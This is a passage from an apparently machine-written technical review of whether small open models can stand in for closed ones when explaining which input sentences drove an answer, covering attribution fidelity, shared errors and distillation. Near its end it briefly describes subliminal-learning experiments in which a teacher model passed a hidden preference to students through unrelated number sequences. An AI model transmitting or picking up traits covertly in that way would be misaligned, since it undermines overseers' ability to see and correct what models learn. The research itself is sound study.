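Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues tested the smaller model on 1,041 held-out questions about GPT-4.1, and it found the right source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models they compared it with, read the whole conversation and found the right source 60.4% of the time.

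The "right source" is the step named in the benchmark's annotations, which GPT-5.6 proposed and human reviewers checked. Reviewers initially questioned 17.6% of the sources, each time because another step was also plausible, and settled these cases by discussion. Nobody deleted the annotated step to check whether GPT-4.1 would have acted differently. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues explicitly distinguish the visible basis of an action from its cause inside the acting model.

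In one of their examples, the annotated source may not be what caused the action. A customer-service agent running on GPT-4.1 finds the ZIP code 77242 in a customer's order history at step 12, uses it in one update at step 17, and later uses it again in the update that the auditor is asking about. The annotated source is step 12, so the small models' choice of step 17 counts as an error. But GPT-4.1 may well have copied the ZIP code from step 17, in which case step 17 would be the better causal explanation. Deleting step 12 alone might not change GPT-4.1's action, because the code would still be there at step 17.

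When asked where a value came from, the small models found the annotated source only 36.5% of the time, compared with 67.7% for Claude. In 73.3% of their mistakes, they chose a later mention of the same information. They did much better on questions about policies (85.9%) and unsafe actions (94.8%).

In a further experiment, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues used conversations in which the acting model was an open one, Qwen3.5-9B, so that they could compare the sources it found with those found by other models. They also measured how often each model would have taken the same action as Qwen. Models that agreed with Qwen's actions more often were not consistently better at finding sources. Two IBM Granite models agreed with Qwen's actions much less often than Qwen did with itself when run again, yet they ranked the annotated sources higher than Qwen did.

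The Granite models beat Qwen's own measured attributions, which would be impossible if the standard were Qwen's own response to deletions. This confirms that the benchmark measures how well a model reads a conversation. That ability is useful for an auditor, and the results are good evidence that small models have it. They reveal little about whether small models rely on the same parts of a conversation as GPT-4.1, so they neither support nor contradict the median of .4.

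### The same two models, at .88 and at most .555

AttriBoT, by Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, does measure how deletions affect the target. Both models score the target's original response with and without each sentence.

Their main comparison uses 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles while ignoring irrelevant paragraphs. The context has 41 sentences on average. With Llama 3.1-70B as the target, the attributions correlated at .94 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and .88 for the 1-billion-parameter one. Squaring these correlations to match the other figures gives about .88 and .77.

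An obvious explanation is that the models belong to the same family, so their training data and design have much in common, unlike those of Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o. Family does seem to matter. When Liu, Kandpal and Raffel replaced the small Llama with Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5-7B, the surrogate was somewhat worse at finding the sentences with unusually large attributions. In Chlenski and colleagues' experiment on BoolQ, two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, versions 3.1 and 3.3, had the highest score, .826.

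But family can't be the whole explanation, because both studies compared Llama 3.1-8B with Llama 3.1-70B. In Chlenski and colleagues' study, that pair is one of the 30 in the open-to-closed group, where the highest attribution fidelity was .555. The small model therefore accounts for about 88% of the variance in the large model's attributions on HotpotQA, but at most 55.5% on BoolQ. The difference must come from the task or the way of measuring.

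The high scores are probably due partly to the length of the context. Most of the 41 sentences in a HotpotQA context are irrelevant, and deleting one of them has almost no effect on the probability of the response. Deleting one of the few that contain the answer can make the response far less probable. Because large values dominate a correlation, two models can get a high score just because the same few deletions have large effects on both.

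An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a context has 40 sentences, and one of them has an attribution of 8 in both models. The attributions of the other 39 vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two models' values for them are unrelated. The models then agree about a single sentence and nothing else. Their expected correlation is nevertheless about

$$\frac{8^2/40 - 0.2^2}{8^2/40 + 0.5^2 \cdot 39/40 - 0.2^2} = \frac{1.56}{1.80} \approx .86$$

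or .75 when squared (0.2 is the mean attribution). BoolQ prompts have only about eight segments each, so there are fewer irrelevant sentences to make the important one stand out.

The type of question also differs. The answer to a HotpotQA question is often a name or a date that appears in only a few places in the context, so deleting the sentence that contains it will make almost any model less likely to produce it. On a yes/no question, a model can favor one answer even without the passage, and the same sentence can make one model more likely to answer "true" and another more likely to answer "false".

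HotpotQA's human annotations, which mark the sentences needed for each answer, support the same conclusion. AttriBoT combines small surrogates with other shortcuts, such as testing whole paragraphs before single sentences and reusing earlier computations. Its fastest settings were more than 300 times as fast as computing the target's attributions in full. They lost only about 10% of the agreement with the human annotations, but more of the agreement with the target's own attributions. If people, small models and large models all pick out the same sentences, the most likely reason is that the question largely determines which sentences are relevant.

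AttriBoT's result is still useful to someone who wants to know which of 41 sentences an answer came from, because they only need to find the few that matter. The small model can also serve as a filter, because the ten sentences that Llama 3.1-8B ranked highest included 85% of those with unusually large attributions in the 70-billion-parameter model. One could then delete just those ten from the target's input and measure the effects directly, so the surrogate's scores would not need to be accurate.

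AttriBoT therefore conflicts with the claim that a small model's attributions generally account for about 40% of the variance in a large one's, but it doesn't show that Chlenski and colleagues measured wrongly. Attribution fidelity depends on both the pair of models and the task, and moving from yes/no questions to HotpotQA can change it more than replacing an 8-billion-parameter surrogate with a 1-billion-parameter one. Neither study tested a closed model on questions like HotpotQA's, so we don't know whether a small Llama would score near .88 against GPT-4o on them.

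## On which inputs, and with which pairs of models, does the explanation carry over?

The attribution fidelity of about .4 between open and closed models summarises thousands of BoolQ prompts, and agreement varies widely among them. Chlenski and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4o prompt by prompt with Qwen 2.5-14B, its best open surrogate in their study. They wanted to find out whether Qwen's own behaviour indicates the prompts on which it can explain GPT-4o.

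### When the answer depends on one sentence

Their indicator is how strongly the surrogate's answer rests on a single sentence of the passage. They call this the surrogate's support. With ℓ for the surrogate's log-odds and *a<sub>i</sub>* for its attribution of passage sentence *i*,

$$\text{support}(x) = \max_i \; a_i(x) \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\ell(x))$$

The sign is +1 if the surrogate answers "true" and −1 if it answers "false". Multiplying by it makes a sentence's attribution positive when the sentence favours the surrogate's answer. In the Ansel Bridge example, the surrogate answered "Yes" and its largest attribution was 2.39, for the sentence about cyclists and walkers, so the support is 2.39. Computing support requires no queries to the target, so one can sort all the prompts before paying for any calls to a closed model.

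Chlenski and colleagues sorted the BoolQ prompts by Qwen's support and separated the top third from the rest. They then measured how often the two models share a top sentence, meaning the passage sentence whose deletion changes the log-odds most. The models shared one on 82% of the prompts in the top third and 47% of the rest. On the top third, choosing a sentence at random would succeed 29% of the time. Choosing the sentence that shares the most content words with the question, which requires no language model, would succeed 63% of the time.

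A keyword search can therefore reproduce much of the agreement, although Qwen makes about half as many mistakes (18% against 37%). Qwen is also better at showing how much each sentence matters. Once each prompt's average is subtracted, the sizes of Qwen's attributions account for 61% of the variance in the sizes of GPT-4o's, compared with 26% for the number of shared words.

A finer division into nine groups shows a fairly steady rise. From the lowest support to the highest, the rate of shared top sentences goes from 41% to 93%, and attribution fidelity on passage sentences goes from below .1 to .68. Some of this rise is expected, because when no sentence has much effect on the surrogate's answer, tiny differences decide which one ranks first, and there is little variation from which to compute a correlation. The surrogate also offers no clear explanation on those prompts, so it makes sense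 to set them aside.

The split works for all six models that Chlenski and colleagues queried through APIs. It also works when the surrogate is Llama 3.1-8B, which is smaller and less accurate than Qwen. The table shows the share of prompts with the same top sentence.

| Target | Qwen 2.5-14B: top third | Qwen 2.5-14B: rest | Llama 3.1-8B: top third | Llama 3.1-8B: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 47% | 79% | 42% |
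| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 43% | 70% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83% | 46% | 81% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 86% | 53% | 82% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 86% | 52% | 84% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 50% | 81% | 45% |

The six targets don't agree with each other any better than they agree with Qwen. A typical pair of targets shares the top sentence 78% of the time on Qwen's top third and 49% on the rest. Replacing Qwen with a much larger model would therefore gain little on these prompts. Support is probably high when one sentence in the passage states the answer and most competent models use it.

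Which prompts fall in the top third also depends on the surrogate. Only about 63% of the prompts in Qwen's top third are also in Llama's. When a prompt is in both top thirds, the two surrogates pick the same sentence 90% of the time. Requiring two surrogates to agree would be a natural way to tighten the filter, but Chlenski and colleagues don't report how often the surrogates' shared choice is also the target's.

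They fitted no parameters to get these results, so overfitting is less of a worry. But they tested support only on BoolQ, and the cut at one third is arbitrary. On a different task, the top third may not reach 80%.

### Why confidence doesn't work as a filter

Chlenski and colleagues tried a simpler approach, trusting the surrogate when it is confident, meaning when its log-odds are far from zero. This didn't raise the rate of shared top sentences for any of the twelve pairings of the two surrogates with the six targets. For Qwen, the typical rate was 57% on the most confident third of prompts and 61% on the rest.

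The reason is that confidence can be high and support low when the model's answer doesn't depend on any one sentence. If a passage states the decisive fact twice, for example, deleting either statement barely changes the answer. The same can happen when the wording of the question gives away the answer, or when the model remembers the fact from training.

The two measures select quite different prompts. If they were unrelated, a third of the highest-support prompts would also be among the most confident third, but the overlap is about 18% for Qwen and 26% for Llama.

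The target's confidence is a little more useful. Ranking prompts by it gives an attribution fidelity of .59 on the top third, as high as ranking by Qwen's support. But fidelity on the remaining prompts is .38, compared with .16 when ranking by support, so confidence separates high-fidelity prompts from low-fidelity ones less sharply. Ranking by confidence also raises the rate of shared top sentences only from 58% to 66%, and it requires one query to the target per prompt.

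In another experiment, they grouped the prompts by the average confidence of four Qwen models and correlated those models' attributions within each prompt. The average squared correlation rose from .27 in the least confident fifth of prompts to .61 in the most confident, so confidence does go with stronger correlation, at least within one family. But this result overstates how useful confidence is to an auditor who wants to know which sentence decided the answer, and support is clearly the better choice for that purpose.

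### Answers that rest on what the passage leaves out

The filter works much better when Qwen answers "true" than when it answers "false". For "true" answers, Qwen and the target have the same top sentence on 80% to 90% of high-support prompts, depending on the target, and on 40% to 56% of the others. For "false" answers, they have the same top sentence on 53% to 68% of high-support prompts and 44% to 52% of the others.

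Chlenski and colleagues explain this by how BoolQ passages support an answer. A passage usually states the fact behind a "true" answer in one sentence, while a "false" answer often depends on information being absent from the passage. For example, the question might be "Does the Ansel Bridge charge a toll?" None of the four sentences mentions a toll, so a model may well conclude that there isn't one. Deleting any single sentence doesn't change that, so the attributions will all be small, and which sentence ranks highest will be more or less accidental.

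Some "false" answers are based on a specific sentence in the passage. If the question is "Can cars use the Ansel Bridge?", sentence 3 directly rules out "true", and an explanation should carry over about as well as for a "true" answer. Chlenski and colleagues don't separate these cases from other "false" answers, so their figures for "false" answers probably average over some good explanations and many empty ones.

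The filter partly protects against the problem, because silent passages tend to produce low support. The correct answer is "true" for about 62% of the BoolQ questions, but the surrogates answer "true" on 82% to 86% of the prompts in their top thirds, so the evidence for the filter comes mostly from "true" answers. A task in which the important answers are negative, such as checking that a contract contains no penalty clause, would need its own test.

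### Explaining the target's mistakes

People often want an explanation because the target got something wrong, and a surrogate helps in these cases only if it makes the same mistake. When Qwen gives the same wrong answer as the target, the two share the top sentence on 66% to 80% of Qwen's high-support prompts. When the target is wrong but Qwen is right, the rate falls to between 40% and 49%, no better than on low-support prompts.

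This is expected. Suppose the target gives too much weight to the two traffic lanes and wrongly outputs that the bridge is open to cars. The explanation from a surrogate that correctly outputs "closed" will cite sentence 3, which shows why that answer is right but not what misled the target.

Liu, Yu and colleagues, who tested surrogates' explanations by neighbourhood accuracy, avoid such cases by using an explanation only where surrogate and target give the same answer, and querying the target directly where they differ. This check is sensible and takes only one extra call to the target per prompt, but it excludes every mistake that the surrogate doesn't share. The number of mistakes left to explain depends on how often two language models make the same mistake.

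### How often two models make the same mistakes

Simple agreement rates are a poor guide to this, because accurate models agree often whether or not they have anything in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1 - a_1)(1 - a_2)$$

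Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of questions on which the two models agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are their accuracies. If each model is right on 90 of 100 questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they are expected to agree on 82. If they share five of their ten mistakes, they agree on 90, and *k* is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or .44. For two equally accurate models, *k* equals the correlation between their mistakes.

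On multiple-choice questions, error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident the models are. Goel and colleagues therefore replace *c*<sub>obs</sub> with the probability that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For a question with *n* options, chance agreement becomes

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1 - \bar{p}_1)(1 - \bar{p}_2)}{n - 1}$$

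where each *p̄* is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option. They call the result chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It is 0 for models that agree only as much as their accuracy implies. For a closed model that returns no log-probabilities, one can assign a probability of 1 to the option it chose and 0 to the others.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard whose questions have four options, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random wrong choices. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

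Newer models also share many mistakes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their mistakes correlated at .46 on a mixture of benchmarks and at .38 on the harder MMLU-Pro. If a surrogate and its target are each wrong on 10% of questions, a correlation of .46 means that the surrogate misses about half of the questions that the target misses. The surrogate's explanations would be unreliable on the other half.

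Some of these shared mistakes may be correct answers that were marked wrong because the benchmark's answer key is faulty. Every good model would then seem to fail the same question. Chen found that all 67 models in a larger pool missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Faulty answer keys could account for some of those 17, and very hard problems for others.

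How similar two models look also varies with the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's errors in forecasting 568 events correlate at .74. Forecasting inflates such correlations, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares how far models' responses deviate on 62 tasks. There, Claude and Gemini correlate at only .12, while most of the other models correlate with each other at about .90. A surrogate that shares a target's mistakes on one benchmark may therefore not share them on another.

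### Choosing the pair

Among the five open models that Chlenski and colleagues ran themselves, only the smallest, Qwen 2.5-0.5B, clearly failed as a surrogate. Its log-odds for "true" and "false" questions overlap heavily, so it can barely tell the answers apart and can't provide a useful explanation. Models with more than three billion parameters separate the two kinds of question clearly.

Above that point, size seems to matter much less. Qwen 2.5-14B does better than Llama 3.1-8B in the table above, but usually by only a few percentage points. The minimum size may be lower on other tasks. On HotpotQA, even the one-billion-parameter Llama that Liu, Kandpal and Raffel tested was a good stand-in for the 70-billion-parameter one. Its task was easier, though, because it only had to react to an answer that the large model had already written. In practice, the surrogate probably needs to be able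 to do the task, whatever its size.

Models from the same family usually have somewhat more similar attributions. Chlenski and colleagues' eleven models form 13 pairs within a family and 42 across families, with these median attribution fidelities:

| Benchmark | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences | .489 | .439 |
| BoolQ, single words | .258 | .161 |
| ANLI, round 1 | .371 | .307 |
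| ANLI, round 2 | .304 | .247 |
| ANLI, round 3 | .326 | .259 |
| RACE | .394 | .320 |
| WinoGrande | .077 | .167 |

Higher attribution agreement within a model family is one of the few conditions tested on several benchmarks, and it holds on all of them except WinoGrande, where attributions agree poorly in any case. The table may understate this advantage, because the weak Qwen 2.5-0.5B appears in three of the 13 same-family pairs but only seven of the 42 others. Prediction fidelity on BoolQ would not reveal the advantage, because it is about the same within families (.710) and across them (.726).

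Still, a capable model from another family can do better than a weaker one from the same family. Qwen 2.5-14B finds the top sentence of both 70-billion-parameter Llama models slightly more often than Llama 3.1-8B does, although each surrogate was tested on its own top third. The study includes no open model related to GPT-4o or Gemini, though OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma models would be obvious candidates.

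Research on shared mistakes also finds a modest effect of family. In Chen's data, mistakes correlate at .53 within families and .46 across them on the mixed benchmarks, and at .40 and .38 on MMLU-Pro. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models from the same company choose the same wrong answer 2 to 7 percentage points more often. Accuracy made a bigger difference on HELM. Their regression predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of shared errors, compared with 60% for average models. They also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, with no publicly stated connection between them, so company names are an unreliable guide to which models are related.

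Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why family may matter so little for the number of shared mistakes. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

How often two models make the same mistake depends partly on how often each is wrong, not only on how strongly their errors correlate. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal vectors. Errors correlated more strongly between models of the same family (.36) than between models of different families (.26), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another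 type of classifier, the share was slightly higher across families. An auditor who chooses a surrogate from the target's family is therefore unlikely to be able to explain many more of the target's mistakes.

A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned one has also been trained to follow requests. Chlenski and colleagues gave 100 BoolQ prompts to both versions of several Qwen models. The log-odds for "true" and "false" questions moved further apart as the tuned models grew, but stayed near zero in the base models at every size, up to 32 billion parameters. Base models may know some of the answers without putting them into the first token, but their log-odds give an auditor almost nothing to explain. All the fidelity scores come from tuned models, so how well a base model could explain a tuned one remains untested.

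The task can matter more than any of these properties. Support seems to explain the differences between tasks better than difficulty alone. Fidelity is highest on high-support BoolQ prompts and on HotpotQA, where one or a few sentences usually contain the answer, but attribution fidelity doesn't fall steadily as ANLI gets harder over its three rounds. Liu, Yu and colleagues expect small surrogates to do worse on tasks that demand extreme reasoning, such as complex symbolic logic. That seems plausible, because the answer then depends on how a model combines many pieces of information, but neither their experiments nor BoolQ tests it.

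### Should surrogates improve as models grow more alike?

Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose strongly with accuracy on two sets of difficult questions, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with their own measure. Errors in the answer keys may contribute to this pattern, since they account for a larger share of the apparent mistakes as models improve.

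Liu, Yu and colleagues cite this kind of similarity as a reason to expect small models to explain large ones. It should help somewhat, because if the surrogate and target give the same answer more often, fewer prompts fail the check for matching answers, and the surrogate shares more of the errors an auditor wants to understand.

But Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, while a surrogate is usually weaker than its target. Two frontier models can become more alike without a small open model becoming more like either.

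Similar mistakes are also weaker evidence of similar reasons than they might seem. Goel and colleagues use mistakes as a stand-in for internal mechanisms, citing an argument that models with similar mechanisms make similar mistakes, but models can also make similar mistakes through different mechanisms. On BoolQ, when Qwen and the target give the same wrong answer, they share a top sentence on 66% to 80% of high-support prompts, slightly below Qwen's overall range of 76% to 86%. BoolQ has only two possible answers, so two models can easily give the same wrong one for different reasons. A shared mistake among ten options would be stronger evidence, but nobody has yet compared attributions in that case.

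A direct test would measure attribution fidelity across successive generations of models. The closest evidence so far compares GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-4.1, and both surrogates find the top sentence less often for the newer model. This can't establish a trend, because it is a single comparison and missing log-probabilities exclude more of GPT-4.1's prompts. But it is a reason to retest a surrogate when the provider replaces the target model, even if the new model is more accurate.

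## Does training an open model to imitate the closed one make its explanations more faithful?

An auditor who finds no open model that responds like the target can try to make one by distillation, which means training an open model (the student) on the answers of the target (the teacher). Most people who distil a model want a small one that is cheap to run and performs almost as well as a large one. An auditor also needs the student to rely on the same parts of the input as the teacher.

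### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

In distillation, teacher and student read the same input, and a training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. For each predicted token, the algorithm tries to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = -\tau^2 \sum_{t} P_T^{(\tau)}(t)\, \log P_S^{(\tau)}(t)$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, *P<sub>T</sub>* is the teacher's probability for token *t*, and *P<sub>S</sub>* is the student's. The temperature τ divides every score before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, so unlikely answers count for more. In the Ansel Bridge example, the target gives "Yes" 95% and "No" 5%, which become 68% and 32% at a temperature of 4. The loss is lowest when the two models' probabilities are equal. Developers often add a loss that penalizes wrong answers, but an auditor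 should leave it out because the student should copy the teacher's mistakes too.

For a yes/no question, a short list of log-probabilities is nearly as good as the full set. If the API returns only text, the student has to learn from the teacher's written answer *y*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log P_S(y \mid x)$$

If the target answers "Yes" to the question about the bridge, this loss is lowest when the student gives "Yes" a probability of 100%. A single reply therefore trains the student on the target's answer but not on the probability the target gave it. Training on many sampled replies to the same question supplies that information, because the average loss approaches the full loss at a temperature of 1, but it takes many more queries.

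Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, compared a text-only method with two that use the teacher's probabilities. The teachers and students were Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. All three methods improved the students' results on mathematics and commonsense questions by similar amounts, but only the two that use probabilities helped on open-ended instructions. These results concern the students' accuracy, not their fidelity to the teachers.

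### Do students match their teachers?

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often student and teacher networks choose the same label. On handwritten digits, a small network trained to copy another of the same design agreed with it on more than 99% of test images. On photographs in 100 categories, a larger student agreed with its teacher on less than 80%, even though the two had the same design and the student could in principle have matched its teacher perfectly.

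The student failed to match its teacher fully, mainly because training didn't find the right weights. In a simplified version of the experiment, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the images it had trained on, and on 83% after more than sixteen times as many passes through the data. Using more varied training images helped the student match the teacher somewhat better on new images, but made it harder to get the student to match the teacher on the training images.

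Stanton and colleagues also included a control that later studies often lack. They trained another student to imitate an unrelated teacher, then measured how often it agreed with the original teacher. It often agreed nearly as much as the student trained on the original teacher's outputs. Most of the agreement therefore came from the student and teacher both being good at the task, and imitation added little.

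More recent work has not overturned this. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that agreement always stays below 100%, even when a network learns from another of the same design. Ramesh and colleagues found higher agreement in language models. Their small Qwen students agreed with a 14-billion-parameter teacher on 89.1% of the problems in one arithmetic collection and 94.5% in another. But accurate models would often agree on such simple problems anyway.

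Ramesh and colleagues also compared the reasoning that students and teachers wrote out before answering, by counting shared sequences of words. Distillation made the students' reasoning more similar to the teacher's than ordinary training did, but students whose reasoning was closer to the teacher's were not more accurate. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that distillation may not preserve the teacher's way of reaching decisions. This evidence is indirect, because shared wording doesn't show which facts an answer depended on.

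*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly learned its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitator also used one 81% of the time, compared with 13% before training and 83% for a second reply from ChatGPT itself.

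Broad imitation of ChatGPT did not improve the models' factual knowledge in the same way. The 13-billion-parameter model answered 20% of factual questions correctly before training and 15% afterwards. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained it on some 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar questions, it reached 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. The models are old, but the difference between broad and narrow imitation is still relevant. An auditor who wants to explain loan decisions only needs an open model that imitates the target on loan applications. Gudibande and colleagues left open the legal questions about such copying. A provider's terms may restrict it, so the auditor should read them before collecting data.

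### Better imitation, same attributions

Even if the surrogate learns to give the target's answers, its attributions may not improve, and the bridge example shows why. On the intact passage, the surrogate gives "Yes" a probability of 93% and the target gives it 95%. At a temperature of 1, the surrogate's loss is 0.202, and the lowest possible loss is 0.199. The surrogate relies on the wrong sentence, but training on this passage would hardly change that, because there is almost no error left to reduce.

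Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested something similar for a different kind of attribution, which identifies the training examples that influenced a model's output. Methods for this usually need the model's gradients, so Zhang and colleagues instead computed gradients on a proxy model trained on the same data. They made two versions of each proxy, one of which also learned from the target model's outputs.

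A proxy's score measured how well its attributions predicted the order of outputs from 50 versions of the target, each retrained on a random subset of the training data. A score of 1 means the predicted order matches the actual order exactly, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | Score without distillation | Score with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
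| ResNet-9 (images) | same design | 1.00 | .324 | .332 |
| ResNet-9 | smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | .284 | .312 |
| ResNet-9 | deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | .277 | .270 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | .099 | .105 |
| ResNet-9 | plain convolutional network | 0.06 | .137 | .118 |
| Music Transformer | same design, half the layers | 0.52 | .448 | .454 |
| GPT-2 (text) | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | .165 | .168 |
| GPT-2 | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | .104 | .100 |

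Distillation brought the proxies' output probabilities closer to the target's but made their attributions no better. Across the 15 proxies that Zhang and colleagues could score, it raised the attribution score by an average of .003 and lowered it for six.

The proxy's architecture (the way its layers are built and connected) mattered much more. The deeper ResNet-9 scored almost three times as high as ResNet-18, though the two are about the same size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy should come from the target's architecture family. A shared family name isn't enough, though, since ResNet-18 is also a ResNet and did worse than the plain convolutional network. The advice is hard to follow when a closed model's provider does not disclose its design.

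The distillation result is limited evidence against imitation. The score depends on how the target would behave after retraining on other data, while a distilled proxy imitates one trained copy of the target, including the random effects of its training run. Even perfect imitation of that copy might not raise the score. Zhang and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't assess explanations of a single trained model. Attributions computed on GPT-2 before any fine-tuning scored .182, compared with .161 for the fine-tuned version, so the score hardly depends on what the trained target has learned. The score also concerns training examples rather than parts of the input. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that closer outputs automatically improve attributions, but it doesn't settle whether they do when explanations are tested by deleting sentences from the input.

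### Training on changed inputs

A more promising approach is to include the changed inputs in the training data. Without sentence 3 of the bridge passage, the target gives "Yes" 40%, but the surrogate still gives it 87%. The surrogate's loss on this version is 1.28, while the lowest possible loss is 0.67. Training can reduce this large error only by making the surrogate more sensitive to the sentence about the closure.

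An attribution is the difference between two log-odds, so the student's error in an attribution is the difference between its errors on the two versions of the passage:

$$a_{S,i} - a_{T,i} = \bigl[\ell_S(x) - \ell_T(x)\bigr] - \bigl[\ell_S(x \text{ without } i) - \ell_T(x \text{ without } i)\bigr]$$

If the student's log-odds are within 0.2 of the teacher's on both the intact passage and the altered one, its attribution is off by at most 0.4. Training on intact passages limits only the error on the intact passage.

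Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built this idea into the loss in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*. They explained small models that rated restaurant reviews from one to five stars. They wanted to know how a rating would change if the review's opinion of the food, service, noise or ambiance were different. People had edited the reviews to make such changes, for example by turning praise for the food into a complaint.

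The proxy, *S*, trains on two objectives at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname{CE}\bigl(T(x),\, S(x)\bigr) + 3\,\operatorname{CE}\bigl(T(x'),\, S(x + c)\bigr)$$

CE is the same kind of loss as in ordinary distillation. The first term compares the two models on the original review *x*. In the second term, the target *T* receives the edited review *x*′, while the proxy receives the original review followed by a special token *c* that represents the change, such as "food: negative". The proxy thus learns to predict how the target would respond to an edit without needing the edited text.

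Wu and colleagues measured error as the distance between the predicted and actual change in the target's output on new reviews. With BERT as the target, the proxy's error was .45, compared with .74 for the best earlier method and .84 for using a random review in place of the edited one. The proxy's error rose to .63 when the researchers replaced the human edits with existing reviews that differed in the right respect. Giving the human edits to another explanation method reduced its error only from .74 to .73, so the extra data alone can't account for the proxy's lead.

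Another version of the proxy stores each topic in its own slice of the internal vectors. To simulate a complaint about noise, one replaces the noise slice with the one from another review that complains about noise. With BERT as the target, this version was about as accurate as the other. The separate slices make the proxy easy to inspect, but they result from its training objective and aren't evidence that the target stores topics the same way.

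This approach fits the purpose of explanation best of those tested so far, because it trains the student on the quantity that an explanation reports. For a closed model, one could query the target on a few thousand passages with and without each sentence, and train a surrogate on the results. This would be worthwhile only if there were many more passages to explain, since the queries already explain the training passages directly. Even then, the proxy may have little advantage. Wu and colleagues also ran the target on edited reviews written by GPT-3. With human edits as examples, the error was .43 for GPT-2 and .49 for an older type of network, compared with .41 and .54 for the proxy with separate slices.

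### Starting from the teacher's weights

Wu and colleagues initialized each proxy with an exact copy of its target's weights, then trained it to simulate edits. Only the provider of a closed model can start from such a copy, and the starting point may matter a great deal.

Stanton and colleagues tested how a student's starting weights affect its agreement with its teacher by starting the student from a blend of the trained teacher's weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the blend or less, the trained student disagreed with the teacher on many images. At 37.5%, they agreed almost completely. Starting from the teacher's weights before training didn't help, with agreement at 77.1%, compared with 77.2% for a random start. A student therefore benefits from starting near the teacher's trained weights, and an open model whose weights differ from GPT-4o's doesn't have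 that advantage.

Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a teacher's text can also transmit traits it doesn't mention. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats continued sequences of numbers. Students trained only on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and it also appeared in Qwen 2.5-7B. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

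Number sequences have no obvious connection with cats, so the student probably picks up the preference only if its weights already link the two in much the same way as the teacher's do. An auditor who trains Qwen on GPT-4o's answers can't assume the two models share such links. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect Qwen to learn GPT-4o's way of weighing evidence along with its answers.

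### What survives inside the student

Researchers have checked on open models whether students also work like their teachers internally. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a student with half as many layers, on the task of continuing a series of numbers scattered through a text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." To find each model's circuit, the small set of components it needs for the task, Haskins and Adams disabled components one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the correct number fell.

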